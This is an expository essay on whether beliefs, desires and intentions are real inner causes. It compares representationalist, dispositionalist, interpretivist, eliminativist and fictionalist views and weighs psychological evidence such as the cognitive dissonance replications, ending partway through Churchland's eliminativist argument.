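# Realist and non-realist readings of belief, desire and intention, and the evidence each requires

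## What it means to say that someone believes, wants or intends something

Belief, desire and intention are the mental states people mention most often when they explain or predict what someone does. For example, someone might say that Ann took the long way to work because she believed the bridge was closed and wanted to arrive on time. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. Hardly anyone doubts that it is useful, but philosophers disagree about what a speaker claims in saying such things. Roughly, realists think that the speaker is describing states inside Ann that cause her behaviour, and that these states exist. Non-realists deny one or both of these claims.

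The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be so, and that most beliefs are mundane. Belief in this sense requires neither conviction nor reflection. It is a propositional attitude, which is a mental state directed at a proposition, and a proposition is what a sentence and its translation into another language both express. The standard form is "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. Ann may believe, doubt or fear that the bridge is closed, and the proposition is the same in each case. Wanting and intending fit the form less naturally, as in "Ann wants it to be so that she arrives by nine". They also differ from belief in what counts as failure. Ann's belief is mistaken if the bridge is open, whereas her desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken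 if she arrives at half past nine. An ascription is a statement that someone has such a state, whether that person or someone else makes it.

### The driver who forgot

Ann reads an email saying that the bridge on her usual route to work will be closed for a month, and realises at once that she will have to go another way. The next morning she drives her old route, straight towards the bridge. If a passenger had asked whether it was open, she would have said no. She remembers the email only as she nears the bridge. The story adapts one in Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). The driver in that version, Ben, also repeats the mistake the day after, forgets to allow extra time, and persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route passes the shop.

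Five minutes before Ann remembers that the bridge is closed, it is unclear whether she believes it is. She learned of the closure last night, nothing has changed her mind, and she would give the right answer if asked, but she is driving towards the bridge to get to work. The same problem arises with her intention to take the detour, which she formed when she read the email and has not dropped, but is failing to carry out.

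Ordinary English gives limited help in deciding whether the driver believes that the bridge is closed. In a blog post, *Knowledge Without Belief?* (2006), Schwitzgebel noticed that it sounds fine to say that the driver forgot the bridge was closed, and also fine to say that he knew it was closed. He had no clear inclination to say either that the driver believed it or that he didn't. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, then tried a version of the story on passers-by on a university campus in Wisconsin. Of the thirty people asked whether the driver knows that the bridge is closed, 67% said yes. Of another thirty asked whether he believes it, 50% did. The samples are small, and for this story taken alone the difference was not statistically significant. The even split on "believes" suggests that being a competent speaker of English is not enough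 to find the answer, though the question may still have a right answer that fifteen people simply got wrong.

### Four questions

People who argue about whether beliefs are real are often arguing about different things. At least four questions come apart:

1. Are ascriptions ever true?
2. Do they purport to describe an internal state that causes behaviour?
3. Is there such a state, and does it cause behaviour?
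4. Is there always a fact about which belief a person has?

Semantic realism is the view that when people ordinarily say that someone believes, wants or intends something, they mean to describe internal states that cause behaviour. Entity realism is the view that people have such states and that these form a real kind with causal powers. One can easily accept either view without the other. For example, eighteenth-century chemists who spoke of phlogiston meant to describe a substance, but no such substance exists.

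Wright (2002), in *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be?*, draws a similar distinction. On Wright's account, a realist about any kind of talk makes a semantic claim, that its statements have content that can represent aspects of the real world, and a metaphysical claim, that the world contains what those statements can represent. Wright's semantic claim is weaker than semantic realism as just defined. Someone who thinks that "Ann believes the bridge is closed" reports a pattern in Ann's conduct accepts that the statement represents something real but denies that it purports to describe an inner cause. Much of the argument over folk psychology is about whether such statements purport to describe inner causes.

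Mölder's *Belief* (2025) sets out how the two realisms can be held together, separately or not at all. Jerry Fodor's robust realism accepts both, holding that folk psychology is meant to describe inner causes and succeeds. If only semantic realism is true, everyday talk is meant to describe inner causes that don't exist. If neither is true, everyday talk was never meant to describe inner causes, so their absence doesn't undermine it. The remaining combination, which rejects only semantic realism, gets less attention. A psychologist might hold that belief is a real kind, with causal powers that experiments will reveal, but that everyday talk is a poor guide to it because people use that talk mainly to regulate and evaluate one another. For such a psychologist, a survey of how people use the word "believe" would provide little evidence about anything except the word itself.

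These answers partly determine whether ascriptions are ever true. If ascriptions are meant to describe inner causes and there are none, then they all seem to be false, including the ascription to Ann after she remembers and turns the car round. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to reject a premise or find a less demanding sense of "true".

The question whether there is always a fact about what someone believes is harder to place, because there could fail to be one for two different reasons. One is vagueness. Ann at the wheel has some of the features of a believer and lacks others, so she neither clearly has the belief nor clearly lacks it, much as a man of five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Schwitzgebel argues that every leading theory of belief has to allow for cases like this, including theories that appeal to inner representations, since a representation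 can play only part of a belief's role.

Indeterminacy is another problem for realists. Suppose two interpreters have all the evidence of Ann's words and deeds. Each works out a complete account of what she believes and wants, but the accounts conflict and neither can be improved. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson both thought this was possible. Wright explains why it should worry a realist. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, a camera was faulty or someone misused it. Likewise, if ascriptions of belief and desire record facts that exist independently of them, a disagreement about Ann must come from somebody's mistake. If neither interpreter has made a mistake, they are not recording such facts. A realist can reply that even the best interpretation of Ann's conduct might miss a fact about what she believes. Quine ridiculed this reply as the "Myth of the Museum". An entity realist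 can make it sound less mysterious by adding that the missing fact is in Ann's head, where interpreters of conduct do not look.

### How the positions came about

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that a belief is a hidden item behind behaviour. To believe that the ice is thin, Ryle wrote, is to be prone to say so, to skate warily, to shudder, to imagine disasters and to warn other skaters. His account was a precursor of dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason as people who believe it typically do. A few years later Wilfrid Sellars imagined an ancestor, Jones, living among people who can talk only about public things. Jones explains their intelligent but silent behaviour by supposing that inner episodes, modelled on speech, lie behind it, and then teaches his neighbours to report their own. If talk of thoughts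 began as a theory, it could turn out to be false. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), left beliefs out of the strict description of the world while conceding that talk of them is useful.

The dispute took its familiar shape in the 1980s. Fodor defended representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the causal role of a belief. Paul Churchland and, for a time, Stephen Stich defended eliminativism, the view that folk psychology is a bad theory and there are no beliefs. Daniel Dennett and Davidson held an intermediate view, interpretivism, on which to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it. Interest then faded, largely because few philosophers could accept that nobody believes anything.

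Doubt about beliefs has since returned in milder forms. *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of Studia Semiotyczne devoted to a book by Krzysztof Posłajko, distinguishes two main kinds of doubter today. Fictionalists treat talk of belief as a useful fiction. Superficialists, who include dispositionalists and interpretivists, accept that beliefs exist but deny that they are part of the mind's deep machinery. Posłajko's own view, minimal non-realism, is that ascriptions of belief are often true, although beliefs are neither a natural kind nor causes. Expressivists differ somewhat from all of these in holding that someone who ascribes a belief is expressing an attitude or a commitment, not describing a state.

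| Position | Are ascriptions ever true? | Do they purport to describe an inner cause? | Is there such a state, and does it cause behaviour? | Is there always a fact about which belief a person has? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representationalism | Often | Usually yes | Yes | Mostly; a representation may play the role only in part |
| Dispositionalism | Often | No, a pattern of dispositions | Belief does not require one | No, some cases fall in between |
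| Interpretivism | Often | No, whatever makes best sense of the person | Belief does not require one | No, rival interpretations can tie |
| Eliminativism | Never | Yes | No | No, since nobody has beliefs |
| Fictionalism | Only within the fiction | On a literal reading, but that is not the point of making them | No, or no commitment either way | Only where the fiction settles it |
| Minimal non-realism | Often, in an undemanding sense | Yes, and this part of the concept is mistaken | No | Not always |
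| Expressivism | Expressivists disagree | No | Left open | Left open |

Some of these entries simplify the views they summarize. Ted Parent's *Ontology After Folk Psychology* (2024) gives "within the fiction" a fairly exact sense, in which a sentence about someone's mind is true, roughly, if it follows from the folk-psychological story, much as it is true in Conan Doyle's stories that Holmes plays the violin. The entry for dispositionalism reads "does not require one" because a dispositionalist need not reject inner causes. Brice Bantegnie argues in *Studia Semiotyczne* that the relevant dispositions may themselves form a natural kind, which would make dispositionalism a sort of realism.

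The row for minimal non-realism looks inconsistent, because it is unclear how ascriptions can be true if the ordinary concept implies an inner cause and there is none. Posłajko responds by separating the grounds on which people apply the word "belief" from what they go on to infer. The grounds are superficial, mostly what someone says and does, and Ann satisfies them once she has turned round. The mistake is to infer a stored inner cause, and Posłajko would revise the concept to remove that inference. Mölder replies that this makes Posłajko an eliminativist about the concept people have now and something close to a realist about the one they ought to have. That description seems fair, but it is less clearly an objection.

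### Why functionalism does not settle the matter

Many philosophers of mind call themselves functionalists about belief. They hold that what makes something a mental state of a given type is its causal relations, actual and potential, to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to hard drives, which can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, so long as they do the right things when connected to a computer. Perception and inference typically produce beliefs. Beliefs typically produce sincere assertions and combine with desires to produce intentions. For example, if Ann believes that the detour will get her to work, wants to get there and has no stronger contrary desire, she will typically come to intend to take the detour.

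Functionalists identify beliefs by the role they play, which leaves open whether a belief is a separate thing inside the person. Fodor thinks that a representation in the head plays the role, so for him beliefs are inner causes. Dennett can accept the same definition, because as an interpretivist he treats the states that play the role as posits of the scheme we use to make sense of the person. Dispositionalism can even be read as a version of functionalism that identifies beliefs only by what they lead to, and not by what leads to them. Ryle would have objected to this reading, since he did not think that dispositions cause the behaviour in which they show themselves.

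### What would count against an ascription

These differences matter because an observation can refute a statement only if the statement rules it out. Suppose that, five minutes before Ann remembers that the bridge is closed, someone says she believes it is.

For a representationalist, Ann's driving towards the bridge is rather weak evidence that she doesn't believe it is closed, because she may have the information stored in memory without having recalled it. It would be stronger evidence if the barriers baffled her, or if she had to reread the email and took it as news. For a dispositionalist, the driving is itself part of what failing to believe consists in, just as her readiness to give a passenger the right answer is part of what believing consists in. Once an investigator knows all her dispositions, there is no further fact to find. An interpretivist would look for a different account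 of Ann's attitudes that makes better sense of everything she says and does, of which this drive is a small part.

On other readings, Ann's behaviour that morning is hardly evidence for or against the ascription. An eliminativist thinks the ascription is false whatever she does, and expects the sciences of the mind and brain to show that such ascriptions are false of everyone. A fictionalist asks what the folk-psychological story implies about a driver like her. If the speaker is holding Ann to a commitment, as some expressivists would say, then she can drive towards the bridge and still have the commitment, but she is failing to live up to it, so a passenger could reasonably complain.

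The value of Ann's own statement as evidence also depends on what belief is taken to be. When she says "I believe the bridge is closed", she could be reporting an inner state, and she could be wrong about it. Her statement could also be part of the pattern of behaviour that makes her a believer, or a commitment that others may hold her to.

Suppose a neuroscientist could show that, while Ann drove, her brain held an intact trace of last night's email that could affect what she did as soon as something reminded her of it. A representationalist would then have most of the evidence needed to say that she believed all along, but for a dispositionalist the trace would only explain why she was about to remember.

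## Realism: beliefs as stored internal states that cause behaviour

A representationalist can say that the trace the email left in Ann's head is her belief. Representationalism is the most detailed form of entity realism, and critics usually attack Fodor's version. On Fodor's account, believing something requires standing in a particular relation to an internal representation.

The representation is something in Ann's mind that means that the bridge is closed. Fodor thought it was built like a sentence, with parts that stand for the bridge and for being closed, and that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. He called the system of such representations the language of thought. A language of thought need not resemble English, and animals and infants that speak no language could have one.

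The relation makes the representation a belief and not a desire. Philosophers often say that a belief is a sentence in a "belief box" and a desire is a sentence in a "desire box". The boxes are roles rather than places, so a representation is in Ann's belief box if it has the typical causes and effects of a belief, such as serving as a premise in her reasoning. If the same representation were in her desire box, she would be inclined to get the bridge closed.

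*Beliefs as Mental Sentences* (Stich, 1983) explains what it would take for the seemingly absurd idea of sentences in the head to be true. Its example is a tiny screen inside Stich's skull that displays English sentences. If the screen showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, it would have nothing to do with Stich's beliefs. It could instead show exactly what Stich believes, with a sentence about an elephant appearing whenever an elephant does. But if a surgeon could remove the screen without changing Stich's behaviour or experience, it would still only be recording the beliefs.

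The sentences on the screen would have a much better claim to be beliefs if they had causal effects. Suppose that a device scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta". An experimenter could check whether the second sentence contributes to the conclusion by covering it and seeing whether the conclusion still appears. Real brains might hold sentences in a neural code rather than on a screen, much as an audiobook cassette holds sentences that nobody can see by looking at the tape. Stich doubts that there is a fully general account of when a brain state counts as encoding a sentence.

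The hypothesis would explain several features of belief. John can believe what Maggie doubts because the same sentence can play different roles in two minds. David can believe that Bart is a spy without believing that the president of Yale is a spy, even if Bart is the president of Yale, because these are different sentences and David may have only one of them. If Maggie believes that all Italians love pasta and learns that everyone at the party is Italian, she will probably conclude that everyone at the party loves pasta. Her reasoning follows the form of her beliefs, as we would expect if they have the form of sentences.

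### Belief as a scientific kind

Representationalists who argue like this are proposing a hypothesis about the thing the word "believe" refers to, not analysing the word itself, so they can use evidence from any source. The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum go further and defend psychofunctionalism, the view that cognitive science, not common sense, determines what role a state must play to be a belief.

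Porot and Mandelbaum compare belief with gold in *The Science of Belief*. People first identified gold by its superficial properties, and chemists later discovered what the samples had in common. A common-sense functionalist defines belief by platitudes, for instance that someone who sees an elephant will usually believe there is an elephant there. A psychofunctionalist uses such platitudes to locate the subject matter, and expects some of them to be wrong.

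This view is risky because it depends on psychology supplying some laws. Porot and Mandelbaum accept that if no psychological laws turned out to involve hope, hope would not be a category of cognitive science. Hopes might still exist, they add, much as tables exist although quantum physics has no laws about tables. By the same standard, belief is a category of cognitive science only if some psychological laws involve it.

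One proposed law is that people automatically believe whatever they understand, and that rejecting it takes further effort. This "Spinozan" model conflicts with the common-sense view that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. In the experiments that support the model, people read unfamiliar claims, such as that corn is Angola's second major export, and learn whether each one is true or false. When distracted by another task, they tend to misremember false claims as true, but not true claims as false. One could object that people can misremember that a claim was labelled true without believing the claim. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that people also use the claims as premises in further inferences, which is the function of beliefs.

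Realists also cite placebo research to show that beliefs have effects deep inside the brain. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, smokers who wrongly believed their cigarettes contained nicotine showed the same activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, as smokers who rightly believed it. Smokers who had nicotine but believed they had none showed less. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief reports that believing one is getting nicotine affected cravings and this kind of learning more than actually getting it. Patients' belief that they were receiving the powerful painkiller remifentanil doubled its effect, and the belief that they weren't eliminated the effect even though the drug was still flowing.

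These results make it hard to deny that something inside a person corresponds to talk of belief, but they are much weaker evidence about what it is like. Changing what people were told changed a process in the brain. That process might involve a stored sentence such as "this cigarette contains nicotine", but it might equally involve a diffuse change in what the smoker expects.

### Evidence that thoughts have parts

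Fodor's best-known argument starts from the systematicity of thought, which means that people who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. We would expect this if both thoughts used the same parts in a different order, but it would be a strange coincidence if they had nothing in common. Recombining parts would also explain productivity, people's capacity to think thoughts they have never had before.

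The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how good the alternative explanations are. Critics have disputed how systematic human thought is, and some have offered neural networks as models of a mind that doesn't store each belief as a separate item. Representationalists have therefore looked for experimental evidence too. Porot and Mandelbaum point to computer models of how people learn new concepts. Models that have the full set of logical connectives ("and", "or", "not" and so on) match human performance better than models with only one connective or none. This gives some support to a language of thought, though a model can match what people learn and still be wrong about how they learn it.

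A card-sorting task gives more direct evidence that the form of a thought matters. People sort a deck faster and with fewer errors when told to make a pile of the spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of everything that is neither a diamond nor a heart, even though both instructions pick out the same cards. Jerome Bruner and colleagues described this effect in 1956. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to what the sorters believe their task is. Someone following the negative instruction has to recognise a spade and then work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. They argue that if beliefs were only dispositions to put certain cards in a certain pile, the two groups should have had the same belief and performed alike.

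This is good evidence that people represent a task in a particular form. It is weaker evidence about belief in general, because the sorters have just heard an instruction and are holding it in mind while they work. Ann's knowledge of where her office is may not have a form in the same sense. A dispositionalist can also say that being slow and prone to error is part of the negative sorter's pattern of dispositions. That is true, but it doesn't explain the slowness, and representationalists can explain it.

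Semantic priming is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. In a typical experiment, people press a key to show whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise "nurse" more quickly after reading "doctor" than after reading something unrelated. A plausible explanation is that people store representations of doctors and nurses in a network, where activating one partly activates its neighbours. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this as evidence for the concepts that make up beliefs. It is weaker evidence for stored beliefs themselves, because someone could have concepts stored in this way without having a separate stored item for each thing they believe.

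Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 study of unconscious inference by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues as evidence about whole thoughts. People read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When the experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for people to notice, people responded faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not speed up responses to a 3. The sentence and "3" together entail "8", but the sentence and "8" do not entail "3". People therefore seem to have drawn the valid inference without being aware of one of its premises, and to have done so because of the sentence's logical form.

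Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to Stich's device for scanning the screen. However, the participants read the sentence about 3 and 8 only because the task required it, and they had no reason to believe it. The result therefore supports structured representations that interact according to their form, but leaves open whether ordinary beliefs are representations of that kind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that serving as a premise in inference is about as central to belief as anything could be. If structured representations explain inference, then a philosopher who accepts that they exist but refuses to call any of them beliefs has left a core feature of belief unexplained.

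The argument is strong, but it shows at most that believing involves structured representations. Fodor's picture also requires these representations to match, more or less one to one, the beliefs that people ascribe to each other.

### What is left of the argument from dissonance

Early psychofunctionalists had trouble finding laws about belief. The only one they had was roughly that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think philosophers had been looking at the wrong part of psychology, and that social psychologists had been finding such laws since the 1950s. Their main example is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that a person's inconsistent beliefs cause discomfort, and that people relieve it in whatever way is easiest, often by changing one of the beliefs.

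In the classic experiment, which Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, people spent a long time on a pointless task that included turning knobs a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. When everyone later rated how much they had liked the task, those paid $1 gave higher ratings than those paid $20, though one might expect the opposite.

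In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation, someone who got $20 believes that they lied and that they had a decent reason. Someone who got $1 believes that they lied for almost nothing, which conflicts with their belief that they are a good person. If they come to believe that the task was fun after all, they no longer believe that they lied, and the conflict disappears. The explanation needs beliefs about the task, the lie, the payment and the person's own character, and these beliefs have to affect one another because of what they are about. If the explanation is correct, it is natural to think of these beliefs as separate causes.

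Later researchers usually varied how much choice people felt they had instead of how much money they got. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this version on 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students wrote arguments for a policy that students tend to oppose, usually a rise in tuition fees, and believed a university committee would read them. The experimenters told one group of these students to begin. They reminded another that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group also had a choice, but wrote about a neutral topic.

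The students who had a choice felt freer to refuse, rating their freedom at 6.50 out of 9 on average, against 4.44 for those who had no choice. But after writing, their average support for the policy they had defended was 2.60 out of 9, against 2.66 in the group without a choice, although the theory predicts that they should have moved further towards it. The standardised difference was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The 1983 experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues modelled their study had ten people in each group and found an effect of 2.40, and two reviews of the literature had put the average effect at 0.81 and 0.51.

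Students who argued for the policy did end up with attitudes significantly different from those of students who wrote about something neutral, which is consistent with dissonance theory. Vaidis and colleagues also note that the group without a choice may have felt some dissonance, since they too argued against their own opinion. But spending five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees might make higher fees seem more reasonable, even without any discomfort. The comparison between students with and without a choice was meant to separate dissonance from ordinary persuasion, and it did not show the predicted difference.

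Nobody in the replication was paid $1 or $20, so it doesn't directly retest the 1959 experiment, but it does weaken other evidence that realists have used. Porot and Mandelbaum treat a 1974 study as a striking demonstration of what beliefs do. Students in that study who freely chose to write against their own opinions changed their minds, unless they had taken a placebo that supposedly caused stress and could blame their unease on the pill. The study builds on the effect of free choice on attitudes, so the replication makes it much less striking.

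*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), another foundation of cognitive dissonance theory, is less reliable evidence. In it, Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither arrived, the book says, the believers grew more convinced and began to seek converts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite it as evidence that people with very strong beliefs become even more convinced when they encounter contrary evidence.

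In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives to argue that almost the opposite happened. The group had been seeking converts well before the date, and one leading member, a physician, lost his job after trying to convert his patients. When the flood did not come, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved. The observers had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to having "precipitated" the events at the climax of the study. Kelly adds that researchers who later observed other groups through failed prophecies generally did not find the pattern the book describes. Given these problems, realists should stop using this case as evidence.

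The two studies hardly affect the case for the language of thought, because the arguments from systematicity, sorting and unconscious inference don't rely on dissonance. They weaken psychofunctionalism more, because dissonance was meant to supply the laws that earlier versions lacked. Neither study affects some of its other evidence, such as a finding cited by Porot and Mandelbaum that people who care deeply about the Kennedy assassination become more confident in their view after reading evidence on both sides. But even a perfectly reliable dissonance effect would not by itself show that beliefs are stored sentences, because a dispositionalist could say that people find it unpleasant when their dispositions conflict, and that the dispositions then change.

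### Which belief did the causing, and how many are there?

Schwitzgebel (2023) attacks Fodor's picture at length in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*. He targets what he calls industrial-strength representationalism, which makes four claims. The first is that, in the standard case, someone who believes p has a representation with the content p. The second is that this representation is either present or absent, apart from brief or rare exceptions. The third is that rational action and inference result from representations interacting because of their contents. The fourth is that, on any given occasion, a specific set of representations causes the action or inference, rather than other, closely related ones.

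Suppose that Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. A representationalist will say that a desire for beer and a belief about where to find some together caused her to get up. The belief might have been that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the refrigerator door, or that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the usual place. If the description can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten options for each, there are a billion candidates. Schwitzgebel calls the difficulty of saying which of them caused her action the Problem of Causal Specification. If the fourth commitment is right, some exact number of them did, whether one, two or 37. He thinks it would be absurd to insist that there must be an answer, just as it would be absurd to insist that a single precise sentence states the cause of the First World War.

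A realist could reply that some such questions have answers. The card sorters behaved differently depending on whether they represented their task positively or negatively, so an experimenter could tell from their speed and errors which representation they used. But this only works when the choice of representation affects behaviour, and nothing Cynthia does seems to depend on whether she was thinking of beer in the fridge or beer in the door. Realists would do better to give up the fourth commitment as a general claim. They can still hold that something in Cynthia represents the beer and got her off the couch, without assuming that one English sentence captures its content exactly.

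The stored representation could be something like a mental map of the kitchen. Schwitzgebel objects that such a map would imply more than the person believes. If the map contains a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe that. He also doubts that a mind could use such a complicated representation all at once. If the mind uses only the relevant part, the original question becomes which part that is.

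The counting objection is closely related. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine. The same seems to hold for fewer than ten and fewer than 127, with no obvious place to stop. But it is implausible that anyone has stored infinitely many sentences about the number of planets.

The usual reply distinguishes stored beliefs from tacit ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. Most people have never considered this, but they would agree at once because it follows easily from beliefs they have stored. On this account, Cynthia might store a single sentence about four bottles in the refrigerator door and believe the rest tacitly.

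Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, argues that this gives up too much. If even 1% of Cynthia's billion beer beliefs were stored, she would need ten million representations for one trivial matter, so nearly all her beliefs must be tacit. Stored beliefs, which were supposed to be the standard case, would then be rare. Tacit belief is also hard to define without counting things people don't believe. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, yet most people don't seem to believe it until they have done the sum. And if people tacitly believe whatever follows logically from their beliefs, then anyone with contradictory beliefs tacitly believes everything, because everything follows from a contradiction.

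The point about contradictions seems the weakest of these. People can't quickly work out everything that follows logically from their beliefs, and hardly anyone with contradictory beliefs about the date of a meeting is about to conclude that the moon is made of cheese. The example of 112 is harder to answer. A realist could say that tacit beliefs are those the mind would derive automatically, as people seemed to do with the 3 and the 8, whereas adding up digits is a deliberate calculation. The boundary would be vague and would differ between a child and an accountant, but a realist can accept that.

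Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold the stricter view that a person literally believes only what they have stored. They treat whether someone has stored "there are fewer than 127 planets" as a question for experiment. Because inference takes time, someone who has stored only that there are eight planets should, other things being equal, be quicker to confirm that than to confirm that there are fewer than 127. They concede that other things often aren't equal. For example, recalling the password to a website one hasn't visited for years may take longer than working out that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush.

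This is still only a prediction, and Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could test it properly. "Fewer than 127" takes longer to read and understand than "eight", so a slower response need not mean that an inference took place. An experimenter could try to match the sentences for difficulty, or see whether the gap in response times closes once people have practised the supposedly inferred sentence, but neither would be easy.

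The stricter view, that only stored propositions are believed, implies that many ordinary ascriptions are false, including the sensible remark that Cynthia believes there are fewer than a hundred beers in her fridge. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that a scientific account of belief will disagree with ordinary ascriptions in many cases. But Porot and Mandelbaum also cite the success of everyday predictions as evidence that beliefs are real, and that argument becomes weaker the more often everyday ascriptions turn out to be false.

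### Fragments and degrees of access

Schwitzgebel's remaining objection, the Problem of Indiscrete Belief, concerns people like Ann at the wheel and people who forget an old classmate's name over many years. If a representation is either present or absent, it seems the belief should vanish at a particular moment.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer by separating storage from access. A person may fail to recall a stored name yet recognise it on a list. Access comes in degrees, even if storage doesn't. A stored representation can be available to many mental processes or only a few, easily or with difficulty, and under many conditions or few. Ann has the closure stored, and a passenger's question would bring it to mind, but the routine of driving to work does not.

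Porot and Mandelbaum also think that the mind keeps beliefs in separate stores, or fragments, instead of one connected web. They suggest that each fragment is consistent, but that different fragments may contradict or duplicate one another, and that context determines which one is active. For example, the philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He got by with each belief on its own and had never brought all three together.

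The idea that beliefs are stored in separate fragments needs independent evidence, since one can explain any odd behaviour after the event by adding another fragment. Some evidence comes from studies in which people estimate the same quantity several times, such as the percentage of the world's roads that are in India. The average of a person's guesses tends to be closer to the truth than the individual guesses, and the improvement is larger if they wait longer between guesses. Averaging helps when errors are at least partly independent, so people seem to draw on partly different information each time. Rats show something similar. A rat learns in a round cage that a light precedes a shock, and then learns in a rectangular cage that the light is harmless. Back in the round cage, it will sometimes react to the light as it did at first, even though it has had no further shocks.

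Both findings fit the idea that what a mind draws on depends on time and place, but they don't show that it draws on a set of sentences. A dispositionalist can agree that dispositions vary with context. Fragmentation also doesn't reduce the number of stored beliefs, and it increases the number if the mind keeps several copies of the same belief. It still leaves open which sentence within the active fragment sent Cynthia to the kitchen. Fragmentation is a good answer to the forgetful driver and to David Lewis's map of Princeton, but the problems of counting beliefs and identifying which one caused an action need a different answer.

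### What a realist should look for

In the blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2016) said he would immediately abandon dispositionalism if scientists could point to one particular structure and show that it is what a person has when they believe that their daughter is at school.

A realist needs evidence from intervening on the brain, because finding something there that varies with the belief is not enough, as Stich's idle screen shows. Suppose an experimenter could suppress the structure thought to be Ann's belief that the bridge is closed. She should then stop taking detours, stop warning her colleagues, and be surprised by the barriers, while her beliefs about other bridges stay much as they were. Restoring the structure should reverse these effects without anyone telling her again that the bridge is closed. If suppressing it changed only what she said,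 and she still planned her journeys around the closure, the structure would be part of how she talks about the bridge and not the belief itself. And if each of these effects depended on a different structure, with nothing in common between them, there would be no single state for the realist to call her belief.

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is whether Ann can be reminded of the closure or has to be told about it. She may have driven towards the bridge only because she failed to retrieve the belief, and the same could be true if she didn't mention the closure when asked about her route. To show that she lacks the belief, a realist would need evidence that nothing was stored. They should conclude that she had lost the belief, or had never formed it when she read the email, if a range of good cues brought nothing back, she took in the news no faster than someone hearing it for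 the first time, and it had affected none of her choices since the email.

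## Eliminativism, fictionalism and minimal non-realism: doubts that anything inside answers to belief talk

Suppose neuroscientists run the experiment on Ann and find no single structure behind her detours and her warnings to colleagues. This would count against realism, but it wouldn't settle how to treat the sentence "Ann believes the bridge is closed". An eliminativist would call it false, a fictionalist would keep using it as a metaphor, and a minimal non-realist would say that it is true but reveals less about Ann than people assume.

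### Churchland's argument

The best-known case for eliminativism compares folk psychology with failed sciences. In outline, Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued as follows:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and beliefs and desires are things that it posits.
2. It explains little or nothing about much of mental life, including sleep, mental illness, creativity, memory and the way infants learn before they have language.
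3. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and it has lost ground since people stopped explaining the wind and the sea by their moods.
4. Its categories show no sign of fitting into neuroscience and evolutionary biology, which fit well with each other and with physics and chemistry.
5. A theory with this record is a serious candidate for replacement, and the things it posits may go with it, as the spirits of alchemy did.

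To support the first premise, Churchland lists generalisations that people rely on without stating them. For example, someone who fears that p wants p not to be so, and someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will believe q unless confused or distracted. These generalisations resemble laws of physics in form. Laws about mass use relations between the numbers that can replace *n* in "has a mass of *n* kilograms". Similarly, laws about belief use relations, such as entailment, between the propositions that can replace p in "believes that p". If this is right, the word "belief" gets its meaning from a set of laws, and it may refer to nothing if those laws are bad enough.

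Churchland did not present this as a proof, and he allowed that neuroscience might yet find a place for beliefs. Folk psychology's failure to explain sleep may only show that sleep lies outside its scope, just as nobody faults the germ theory of disease for not explaining broken legs. His point about infants is harder to dismiss. If learning consists in acquiring and storing beliefs, it is unclear how anyone learns to form and store them. Fodor answered that the language of thought is innate, which is a large commitment. The fourth premise looks weaker than it did in 1981, because neuroscientists now use belief as an experimental variable, as in the studies of nicotine and remifentanil.

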